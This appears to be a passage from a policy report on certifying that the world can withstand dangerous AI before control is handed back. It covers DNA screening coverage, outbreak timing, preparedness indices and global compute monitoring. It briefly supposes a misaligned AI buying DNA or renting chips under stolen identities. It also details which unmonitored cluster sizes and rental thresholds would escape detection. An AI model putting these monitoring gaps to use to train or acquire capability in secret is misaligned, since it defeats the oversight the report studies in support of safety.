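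The trial can't show what later models do. Models available at the end of 2026 are far more capable, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also can't show what AI does for experts, who are better at asking the right question and noticing a wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues describe an ongoing debate about whether AI mostly helps experts or novices. The trial was easier than a real attack in that participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain their own materials.

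A certifier could repeat such trials with every major new model, but they would have to be larger and faster. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, a trial needs more than 500 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Hong and colleagues published about six months after their last session, and by then developers had released newer models.

### How many DNA orders does anyone check?

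Almost everyone who wants to engineer a dangerous pathogen needs synthetic DNA, and most have to buy it. Suppliers can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. IFP examined more than 200 other points where someone could interrupt an attack and found none as promising. Ordinary regulators can enforce this screening, so it does not require a controller.

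Screening coverage looks much higher when measured by market share than by number of providers. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) estimates that members of an industry consortium that screens voluntarily have about 80 percent of the world market, and infers that about one order in five goes unscreened. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also puts unscreened orders at 20 percent and adds that nobody formally oversees the quality of the screening. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only 69 of more than 700 known providers, or less than 10 percent, have screening that outsiders can identify.

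The two figures are compatible if the companies that screen are mostly large. The share of companies that screen is more useful to a certifier, because an attacker can choose a small supplier. The count of 69 may be too low, since some companies could be screening without saying so.

IFP proposes that more than 80 percent of companies selling synthetic DNA or the machines that make it should screen both orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) restated the target in November. The target comes partly from a model of a would-be attacker who may give up, meet a supplier that screens, or try another supplier. In this model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent achieves almost nothing, because the attacker can still easily find a supplier that doesn't screen. The benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60 percent.

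IFP also wants 90 percent of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent of providers screen and 90 percent of those do it well, 28 percent of all providers would still either not screen or miss a dangerous order, so the target relies heavily on deterrence. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 percent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid. The comparison is weaker for a misaligned AI that orders through a stolen identity, because prison wouldn't deter it, although the risk of discovery might.

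For the same reason, IFP advises against publishing a list of companies that screen, because attackers would know to avoid them. Without a list, it is harder for rival governments to check the coverage figure for themselves, as they will want to do. An international body could test a secret random sample of providers and publish only the overall result. With 100 providers in the sample and true coverage near 80 percent, the estimate would usually be within about 8 percentage points of the true figure. Red-team studies have found that determined buyers can still get past the industry's screening, so the tests should measure how well providers screen as well as whether they do.

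The United States took a step toward such testing on November 5, 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a new White House policy requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test suppliers itself. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover private buyers, and a future administration could revise it. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the rest of the market.

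Zakaria and colleagues describe proposed laws in the European Union and New Zealand and voluntary guidance in the United Kingdom. By IFP's count, 25 percent of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in the United States, 33 percent in China and 11 percent in the EU. If the United States, China and the EU all required screening and every company complied, coverage would reach 69 percent. Reaching 80 percent would also require about a third of the companies elsewhere to screen. Where screening is voluntary, a company that screens pays for protection that mostly benefits other people, and competitors that don't screen can charge less. AI may reduce this problem. IFP cites a study in which AI-assisted customer checks cost $1.18 each, compared with $14.04 for checks by a person.

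### Why time matters most

Once a pathogen is spreading, the most important quantity is time. If infections double every *d* days, then starting the response *g* days earlier reduces the number of infections at that point by a factor of

2^(*g*/*d*).

Suppose that infections double every five days and that laboratories detect the outbreak 30 days earlier. The outbreak then doubles six fewer times before the response begins, so one that would have infected 64,000 people has infected only 1,000. A health department might trace the contacts of 1,000 people and isolate them, but it would struggle to do so for 64,000. The benefit disappears if officials spend those 30 days deciding what to do.

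The formula also shows how much time better monitoring would gain. If a new test can find an outbreak when it is a tenth as large, the gain is *d* × log₂ 10, or about 17 days when infections double every five days. A two-week wait for laboratory results would cancel most of that gain. Faster reporting may be cheaper than a more sensitive test, and a certifier can easily measure reporting time.

COVID-19 provides some figures on how long countries take to detect a new pathogen after a warning. The World Health Organization's China office learned of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on December 31, 2019. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that among the countries most exposed to travel from China, those that reported a case by February 20 took a median of 28 days from December 31 to find their first one. By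 then they had been warned and knew what to look for. Detecting a pathogen that nobody has announced could take much longer. HIV, for example, had spread for decades before doctors recognized AIDS in 1981.

Unannounced tests would give a better indicator. Laboratories can detect pathogens they were not looking for by sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater samples. Independent testers could add a harmless genetic marker to some samples and record how many days pass before someone reports it to an official who can act. The tests should include poor and remote regions, because an outbreak may begin where nobody is monitoring.

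### Slowing an outbreak until a vaccine arrives

Regulators authorized the first widely used COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, about 330 days after scientists published the virus's genome. In 2021 the G7 governments endorsed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The table shows how many people an outbreak would infect over each period if it started with 1,000 infections and kept growing at the same rate. Real outbreaks slow as people become immune or change their behavior.

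| Doubling time | Infections after 100 days | Infections after 330 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | About 1 billion | More than the world's population |
| 10 days | About 1 million | More than the world's population |
| 30 days | About 10,000 | About 2 million |

Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late for most people if infections doubled every five days. Lengthening the doubling time to 10 days would cut infections by day 100 a thousandfold. Fast vaccines and slow transmission are each much more effective in combination, so a certifier should assess them together.

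A useful indicator would also include the time after a vaccine is authorized, ending when most people in the slowest region are protected. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage with COVID-19 vaccines, even though the rollout was the fastest in history. If factories could make 100 million doses a week (an invented number) and 8 billion people needed two doses each, production alone would take 160 weeks, or about three years. Governments can measure parts of this time in advance by having factories switch to a new vaccine as an exercise and counting the doses they produce each week.

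Masks and clean air can slow an outbreak before anyone knows which pathogen is causing it. Let *R* be the number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. If masks prevent a share *m* of those infections and cleaner air prevents a share *a* of the rest, the outbreak shrinks when

*R*(1 − *m*)(1 − *a*) < 1.

Suppose, as an invented example, that *R* is 3, *m* is 50 percent and *a* is 40 percent. Masks alone would reduce new infections per case to 1.5 and clean air alone to 1.8, so the outbreak would keep growing in either case. Together they would reduce it to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink. This calculation assumes that the two measures work independently. Clean air also does little against a disease that spreads by touch.

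The best indicator of whether a country has enough masks is the number of days essential workers could stay protected without new deliveries. The number of masks alone is a poor guide because reusable respirators last much longer than disposable ones. A stock of 200 million disposable respirators would last 20 million essential workers only ten days if each used one a day. The stock has to last until factories can make enough new ones. In March 2020, the US health department said the country had about 1 percent of the masks it would need in a full-blown pandemic. If hospitals and power companies ran out of protection before new supplies came, essential services could fail even where few people had caught the disease.

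Inspectors can measure how much clean air each person in a building gets from ventilation, filters or germ-killing ultraviolet light. In a room where the air mixes well, doubling the supply of clean air roughly halves the concentration of airborne virus. A certifier could report the share of time people spend in rooms that meet a set standard. This would be more useful than a count of buildings, which would give an empty warehouse the same weight as a crowded school.

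In their chapter on biological risks, Bengio and colleagues list reducing indoor transmission, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and better disease surveillance among the possible defenses, but give no figures for how widespread any of them is. A certifier would need a current survey of protective equipment and indoor air before setting a threshold for either.

### Did preparedness scores predict COVID-19 deaths?

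The Global Health Security Index gives each country a single preparedness score, which would be much easier to use than a list of times and stockpiles. NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit and published it in October 2019, just before the pandemic. It rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, along with their health systems, their compliance with international norms and their general vulnerability. The average score was 40.2, and the United States ranked first with 83.5.

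The scores did poorly in early studies. Haider and colleagues compared them with deaths per million people up to July 1, 2020, and found that countries rated better prepared tended to have more deaths, with a correlation of 0.31. After they accounted for other factors, the score did not significantly predict deaths in either direction. Age did, with each additional percentage point of people aged 65 or over associated with a 10 percent higher death rate. The score also did little to predict how quickly countries found their first case. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* describes other early studies with similarly poor results, including one of all 195 countries and another of the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

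Timing explains some of this. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom, higher scores correlated with more deaths early in the pandemic (0.52). The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attributed the early pattern largely to misclassified deaths, older populations and epidemics that started sooner.

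Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for age and under-reporting across 183 countries. Instead of official COVID-19 deaths, they used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths from any cause above the number expected in normal times, for 2020 and 2021. They then calculated how many people would have died in each country if every age group had died of COVID-19 at the US rate, and divided the country's excess deaths by that number:

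comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths / Σ(*uᵢpᵢ*),

where *uᵢ* is the US death rate in age group *i* and *pᵢ* is the number of people of that age in the country. A ratio of 2 means twice as many deaths as the country's age structure would suggest.

Before the adjustment for age, the correlation between score and excess deaths was 0.11, indistinguishable from zero. Afterward it was −0.39. The relationship remained when Ledesma and colleagues accounted for national income. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found the same kind of reversal after correcting for missing data and age.

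The result did not hold when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths. Their main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, whose scores could reflect what countries had done during the pandemic. Some of the researchers also worked for NTI, according to the GHS Index website.

*The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, describes a study they published in December 2025 that avoids one of these problems by using the 2019 scores. They analyzed islands separately and adjusted for income and corruption. Outside the islands, a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect 26.7 fewer if its score were 10 points higher. On islands the score made no meaningful difference, and average mortality was less than a third as high as elsewhere, probably because islands could close their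 borders. The study's death estimates came from the Global Burden of Disease study. The institute that coordinates that study also produced the estimates behind the 2023 result, so the new study doesn't confirm that result fully independently.

Even if the 2023 result is right, a correlation of −0.39 means the score accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation between countries. The parts of the index also differ greatly in how well they predict deaths.

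| Part of the index | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Capacity of hospitals and clinics | −0.41 |
| Overall score | −0.39 |
| Emergency preparedness and response planning | −0.27 |
| Real-time surveillance and reporting | −0.12 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Medical countermeasures and deployment of staff | −0.11 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |

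The last four correlations are too weak to distinguish from zero, even though they concern the capabilities a certifier would want to measure. The strongest predictor is the general quality of government. Income may explain part of these figures, since rich countries tend to have both effective governments and good hospitals. Still, the figures suggest that a competent government with ordinary equipment may do better than an incompetent one with excellent equipment.

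The index relies on public information, which can show that a country has a surveillance system or holds exercises but gives much less evidence of how well they work. The weak correlations are therefore stronger evidence against checklists than against surveillance or exercises. Broader scores, such as the proposed Societal Capacity Assessment Framework for AI, are likely to have the same problem. A certifier would learn more from how many days a country took to report a planted sample than from the country's claim that it has a laboratory able to detect one.

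## How much of the world's AI computing power must be monitored?

Monitoring computing power, or compute, makes it hard to train a dangerous AI system in secret. It works earlier than patches and vaccines, which protect people from attackers who already have dangerous tools. If governments could reliably detect secret training projects, other defenses would have to stop fewer attackers.

Nobody can monitor every computer, so governments have to decide how much computing power they can safely leave unmonitored. The world now has so many AI chips that even if governments monitored 99 percent of them, the remaining 1 percent could train many powerful models.

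### Why governments can watch chips

Software is easy to copy and hide, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few suppliers. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain and already produces some notable AI chips, so any monitoring system would need its cooperation.

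Compute is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Developers can estimate the number of operations in advance, so a compute limit can prevent a model from being trained.

Under the 2025 MIRI agreement, inspectors would track new chips from the factory until they were installed in a declared facility, and a factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them. For existing chips, each country would have 120 days to find its clusters. It would then update a register of their locations, types and serial numbers at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would remain on record until inspectors had certified their destruction.

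Inspectors would also check what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of an operator's declared work to see whether it gives the same result. With the algorithms of 2025, chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one, so connecting them with slow cables can prevent training while allowing ordinary use.

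Mechanisms built into the chips may eventually do some of this monitoring remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developers would need two to five years to make good versions that could resist a state secretly trying to cheat. Until then, inspectors need physical access to the chips, so the agreement gathers them into a limited number of sites.

### Sixteen chips for five years

The agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The limit applies to each cluster, so a country may have many small clusters outside monitored sites as long as nobody links them.

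The limit on chips makes the limit on training enforceable, because a small cluster takes years to complete a banned run. On paper, an H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable figure for useful work is 4 × 10¹⁴. Over a year, one chip then performs

4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10²² operations.

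Reaching 10²⁴ operations therefore takes about 80 chip-years, or five years on 16 chips. Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume the chips use faster 8-bit arithmetic and use half their capacity for useful work. They call a run that long somewhat impractical.

The rule gives weaker protection against people who modify existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and anyone can download many of them. The agreement bans further training of such models beyond 10²³ operations, but 16 unmonitored chips could reach that limit in about six months, or in ten weeks under the faster assumptions.

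Scher and colleagues set the threshold of 10²⁴ operations below the level at which they expected danger, partly to leave room for better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many operations to train its V3 model, so passing the threshold would not in itself be a catastrophe.

### Why 99 percent can be too little

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If inspectors monitored 99 percent of them, 200,000 H100-equivalents would remain unmonitored. In a year these could perform

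200,000 × 1.26 × 10²² ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations,

or about 2,500 times as many as the agreement allows in one training run. That is enough for 250 runs of 10²⁵ operations, a level that only about 30 models had passed by 2025. If all 200,000 were in one cluster, it would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about three and a half hours.

To make a banned run take at least a year even if someone gathered every unmonitored chip in one place, inspectors could miss no more than about 80 chips. They would have to monitor 99.9996 percent of the world's stock.

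Monitoring a fixed percentage of computing power also becomes less safe as the total grows. Epoch AI finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The table shows what would happen if that growth continued for two more years.

| End of year | World stock (H100-equivalents) | Unmonitored 1 percent | What it could do in a year (operations) | Coverage needed to leave only 200,000 |
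|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 200,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 99 percent |
| 2026 | 66 million | 660,000 | 8.3 × 10²⁷ | 99.7 percent |
| 2027 | 218 million | 2.2 million | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 99.91 percent |

A controller could slow this growth. The MIRI agreement, for example, would let its governing council cap annual chip production, though the cap would presumably end after handover. Scher and colleagues make the same point about coverage, arguing that governments must find existing chips as well as track new ones. New chips will soon far outnumber old ones, but the risk depends on the absolute number of chips left unmonitored.

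### The largest hidden cluster

Governments need to know the size of the largest unmonitored cluster as well as the total number of unmonitored chips. If 200,000 unmonitored chips were split into 12,500 separate clusters of 16, for example, each cluster would need five years to complete a banned run.

Someone could try to train one model across many small clusters. The agreement treats chips as a single cluster if their owners network them to work together, and it restricts research on distributed training. Inspectors would still have to detect that the chips were networked. If distributed training became easy, the total amount of unmonitored computing power would matter more than the size of the largest unmonitored cluster.

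Large clusters are the easiest to find, because their buildings and power use are hard to hide, but they are also the quickest to do damage. The times below again assume 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and the last column gives Scher and colleagues' judgment.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How easily governments could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | Likely to be challenging |
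| 100 | 9.5 months | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Easy |

Clusters of 100 to 1,000 chips are probably the most worrying, because they are small enough that governments might miss them but large enough to complete a banned run within a year. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $3 million to $31 million, which many companies and some criminals could afford. If a check of sales records took 90 days to reveal that a shipment of 1,000 chips was missing, those chips could already have completed three banned runs.

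The right limit after handover need not be 16 chips. It depends on how capable an AI system the world's other defenses can withstand. Let *D* be the number of operations needed to train a system that would overwhelm them, *N* the number of chips in the largest unmonitored cluster, *r* the useful operations that each chip performs per second, and *T* the time before someone finds the cluster. Monitoring is good enough when

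*N* × *r* × *T* < *D*.

Suppose that the world could withstand any system trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that inspectors found every hidden cluster within 180 days (both numbers are invented). The largest tolerable cluster would then have about 16,000 chips, and governments could probably find one that size. Stronger cyber and biological defenses would raise the threshold, making compute monitoring much easier and less intrusive. But nobody knows the threshold's true value, *D*. A certifier could estimate it by testing defenses against existing models, but the estimate would be a poor guide to systems trained in new ways.

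### What anyone knows about the world's chips

The best public figures on the world's chip stock come from Epoch AI, which estimates sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and the press. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for the large majority of AI compute, but omits smaller designers. In most of its 90 percent confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The estimates also don't subtract chips that have worn out, although this probably makes little difference while the stock is growing so fast.

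Such estimates are good enough to show the scale of the problem, but not to measure how many chips are unmonitored. If inspectors subtract the monitored chips from the world total, a 5 percent error in that total makes the answer wrong by a million chips, five times the 200,000 they are looking for. The number of chips running is also uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 is about 16 million H100-equivalents if companies take three months to install new chips, and about 12 million if they take six.

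Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2025. Inspectors could monitor most of it by dealing with those five companies, but other owners' compute, equivalent to almost 6 million H100s, would go unmonitored.

It is harder to tell who uses the chips, since many AI companies rent them. OpenAI has disclosed more about its capacity than its rivals have, yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) could only place its compute at the end of 2025 between 1.25 million and 2.19 million H100-equivalents. The five leading developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute, so monitoring only them would miss most of it.

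Public data are weakest on individual clusters, which matter most for finding a secret project. Epoch AI's separate dataset of clusters covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of global cluster performance, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but other governments cannot check their information.

A certifier could get better evidence by having authorized testers secretly set up clusters of 50, 200 and 1,000 chips for the inspectors to find. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China also each gather intelligence on hidden chips, so the certifier could compare their lists to estimate how many clusters both have missed, much as software reviewers estimate undiscovered flaws. The estimate would probably be too low, because a cluster hidden well enough to fool one country's agencies is likely to fool the other's.

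### Smuggled chips and rented chips

US restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China, in force since 2022, show how many chips can evade controls. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An Nvidia H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. If the SemiAnalysis figure refers to whole data centers, it corresponds to at least a million H100s.

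That would be about 5 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, or nearer 2 percent a year later if growth continued. These shares are small, but a million H100s could perform more than 10²⁸ operations in a year. If China joined an international agreement, its government could find and declare many of these hidden chips, but other countries would have trouble checking whether it had declared them all.

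Until recently, Chinese companies could also use restricted chips legally by renting them abroad. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, issued a rule that it says is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026).

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides significant compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule counts linked data centers as one and covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Data centers already providing such access have 90 days to obtain a license. BIS also now requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia,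 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but exempts many American companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 has 15,840 units, so the threshold is about 758 H100s, or 47 times the limit in the MIRI agreement. A customer who stayed just below the threshold could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 38 days.

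The comparison is a little unfair, because BIS wrote the rule to limit Chinese companies, not to prevent rogue AI. An American or French company may still rent as many chips as it likes. A criminal, or a misaligned AI with stolen money, might do the same by setting up a company in a permitted country. Still, the rule gives data center operators a reason to find out who their customers are and how much compute each one uses. A monitoring system would need the same records for every large customer, whatever its nationality.

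### Better algorithms lower the limit

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continues, a fixed threshold will allow more dangerous models every year. To keep the same protection, governments would have to cut the largest permitted cluster to a third of its size each year, so a limit of *N* chips would become *N* / 3^*t* after *t* years.

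| Years after setting the limit | MIRI's limit of 16 H100s | The invented limit of 16,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16,000 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 5,300 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 590 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 200 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 66 |

Even the generous limit would fall within five years to a size that governments might be unable to detect. MIRI's limit would fall to the power of an ordinary home computer sooner. An H100 is 3 to 10 times as powerful as most consumer computers, so after roughly four years a single home computer could do what 16 H100s could do at the start.

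If 1 percent of the world's AI computing power stayed unmonitored, its effective training power would grow about tenfold a year, with new chips multiplying it by 3.3 and better algorithms by 3. To offset this growth, inspectors would have to raise coverage from 99 percent to 99.9 percent after one year and 99.99 percent after two.

Progress may be less steady than this. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which Scher and colleagues equate to around two years of ordinary progress. A new approach that needed far fewer chips could make compute monitoring useless with little warning. Progress could also slow, since the threefold figure comes from years when researchers could publish freely and had more compute every year.

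Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict AI algorithm research as well as chips. They argue that limiting only one would let AI improve through the other. When handing back control, governments might want to end the research restrictions first, because these interfere with what scientists may study and publish, and keep monitoring chips, which is less intrusive. But once researchers were free to improve algorithms, monitoring chips would start to become less effective.

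Countries outside the agreement cause a similar problem. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling the supply chain could deny them new chips while their old ones wore out. But it acknowledges that these countries could continue research on algorithms and so need smaller clusters. If a country hid 200,000 chips and a tenth of the remaining ones failed each year, 118,000 would still work after five years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, those chips would be as useful for training as 29 million are today.

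Monitoring large training runs also does nothing about dangerous models that already exist. Checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking that nobody is using an old one for harm. In their 2025 proposal, Scher and colleagues thought the models that existed then were unlikely to do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that once developers had trained a system that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control chip use as well as training, which would require more invasive measures.

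### Who keeps watching after handover?

A controller might leave only a few thousand chips unmonitored, but this would be of little use if its inspectors left when it handed back control. All 20 million H100-equivalents would then be unmonitored, and together they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about two minutes. Monitoring can support a finding of defensive stability only if somebody will continue it after handover.

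Monitoring is also a form of control. Under the MIRI agreement, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every training run above 10²² operations, and a central technical body could order a pause. The agreement also allows devices that would let the governing council switch off chips remotely. If one body kept all these powers, it would still have control, and the handover would be partial at best.

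One solution is to separate the power to find out what people are doing from the power to stop them. An agency could keep the chip register and the right to inspect data centers, while legislatures and courts decided what anyone may train. If the agency answered to a court, this arrangement could continue indefinitely. In an emergency, officials could also use the register to identify which machines to shut down, which the players in RAND's exercise did not know.

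Scher and colleagues point to permanent monitoring of this kind in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors in each commercial nuclear plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Companies and governments still run these facilities. The precedents suggest that institutions can sustain permanent monitoring, but they are less encouraging about the technology, because developing AI of a given capability gets three times easier every year, unlike enriching uranium.

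It would be harder to separate the power to monitor from the power to shut down in the chips themselves, because a device that reports what a chip is doing could also be designed to turn it off. Before handover, engineers could remove the off switch, or divide the codes for it among several countries so that none could use it alone. Outside experts would have to verify that no hidden switch remained.

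A central agency could run the monitoring and apply the same rules everywhere, but it would know the location of nearly every important AI chip, information that would be valuable to anyone planning to seize or destroy the chips. Alternatively, states could inspect one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their nuclear arms treaties. No single body would be in charge, but the system could collapse if relations between the main participants broke down.

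It could also collapse because one government changed its policy. According to Morrison Foerster, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the system, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. A certifier who had relied on those licenses would have been wrong within four months.

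If algorithms keep improving, dangerous AI will eventually need no more than a home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Even a stable institution could therefore rely on chip monitoring to protect the world for only a limited number of years after handover, and other defenses must be strong enough to replace it by the end of that period.

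## Can separate indicators add up to a verdict that the world is safe?

Repair times, screening rates, vaccine delays and chip counts come in different units, and a certifier has to turn them into a single yes-or-no answer. The certifier could score each indicator and average the scores, as the Global Health Security Index does, but that index predicted COVID-19 deaths poorly. Even with better indicators, the certifier would need a sound way to combine them and a threshold for declaring the world safe.

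### Scoring Australia

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed a method for assessing how well a country could withstand the risks of advanced AI. They wanted to help developers and governments choose safeguards and policies, and they did not discuss handover. The framework sorts indicators into three groups:

- Vulnerability means the background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm, such as heavy reliance on digital services or a shortage of hospital beds.
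- Coping capacity means the resources for absorbing a shock and recovering from it in the immediate aftermath, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine.
- Adaptive capacity means longer-term measures that make future shocks rarer or milder, such as a rule that suppliers must screen DNA orders.

Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society made no meaningful response. They judged this definition precise but too hard to measure. Defensive stability is similarly hard to measure because it also depends on what would happen if something now present were absent.

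They tried the framework on Australia, using public data, and some of the results point in opposite directions.

| Subject | Encouraging figure | Discouraging figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Top tier of a global index | 15 percent of government entities met required practices in 2024 |
| Health care | 5th in the world for the capacity of its health system | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6 |
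| Risky biological research | 2nd in the world for oversight and responsible science | A score of only 50 percent, and no rule requiring DNA screening |
| Biological and chemical emergencies | 1st in the world for real-time disease surveillance | Two of six surveyed hospitals in Queensland had held relevant training in the past year |

Most of the encouraging figures are rankings. A country can rank second in the world with only half the available points if the others do worse, but a pathogen will not spread more slowly there because other countries are less prepared. Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate an overall score. They report that their main difficulty was the lack of a baseline. Without a defined ideal state or comparable scores for other countries, they could not tell whether Australia's resilience was adequate. Comparable scores would not be enough for a handover, which requires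 an absolute level of resilience.

The framework also leaves out loss of control over AI, so it covers misuse but not misaligned systems. Gandhi and colleagues thought the necessary definitions were still underdeveloped. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies that deploy AI agents and points out that resilience is always resilience to a given threat. A country with excellent hospitals may be no better prepared for an AI system that disrupts its banks, so a certifier has to start from a list of threats and ask how each one could lead to catastrophe.

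### Separate routes and successive layers

Suppose, as an invented example, that rogue AI could cause a catastrophe by five separate routes, and that society has a defense on each one that holds with 95 percent probability in any given year. The average is a reassuring 95 percent. But if the defenses are independent, the probability that all five hold is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

The chance that at least one route is open in any given year is then 23 percent, and one may be enough, according to research that rated offense and defense by domain. The chance that all five defenses hold for ten years is about 8 percent. For a 99 percent chance that all five hold for a single year, each would need a 99.8 percent chance of holding.

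Averaging preparedness scores is worse, because a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Five scores of 80 have the same average as four scores of 100 and a zero, but in the second case an attacker can take the undefended route.

If all five defenses are instead layers on the same route, an attacker has to get through every one of them. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. A certifier therefore has to know how the defenses are arranged and how likely they are to fail together before calculating the overall risk.

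| Chance of catastrophe in a year | Five separate routes | Five layers on one route |
|---|---|---|
| If failures are independent | 23 percent | 0.00003 percent |
| If failures always coincide | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| If failures never coincide | 25 percent | 0 |

A cautious certifier hardly needs to know whether failures on separate routes are independent, because the five chances of failure add up to 25 percent, and the true chance of any failure cannot be higher, however the failures are related. But the argument that layers provide safety depends almost entirely on independence, since without it five layers could be no better than one.

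Evidence suggests that such independence is rare. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) studied how anyone could show that software is reliable enough to fly an aircraft or shut down a reactor. They describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, in the hope that the teams would make different mistakes. Combining the versions improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail too.

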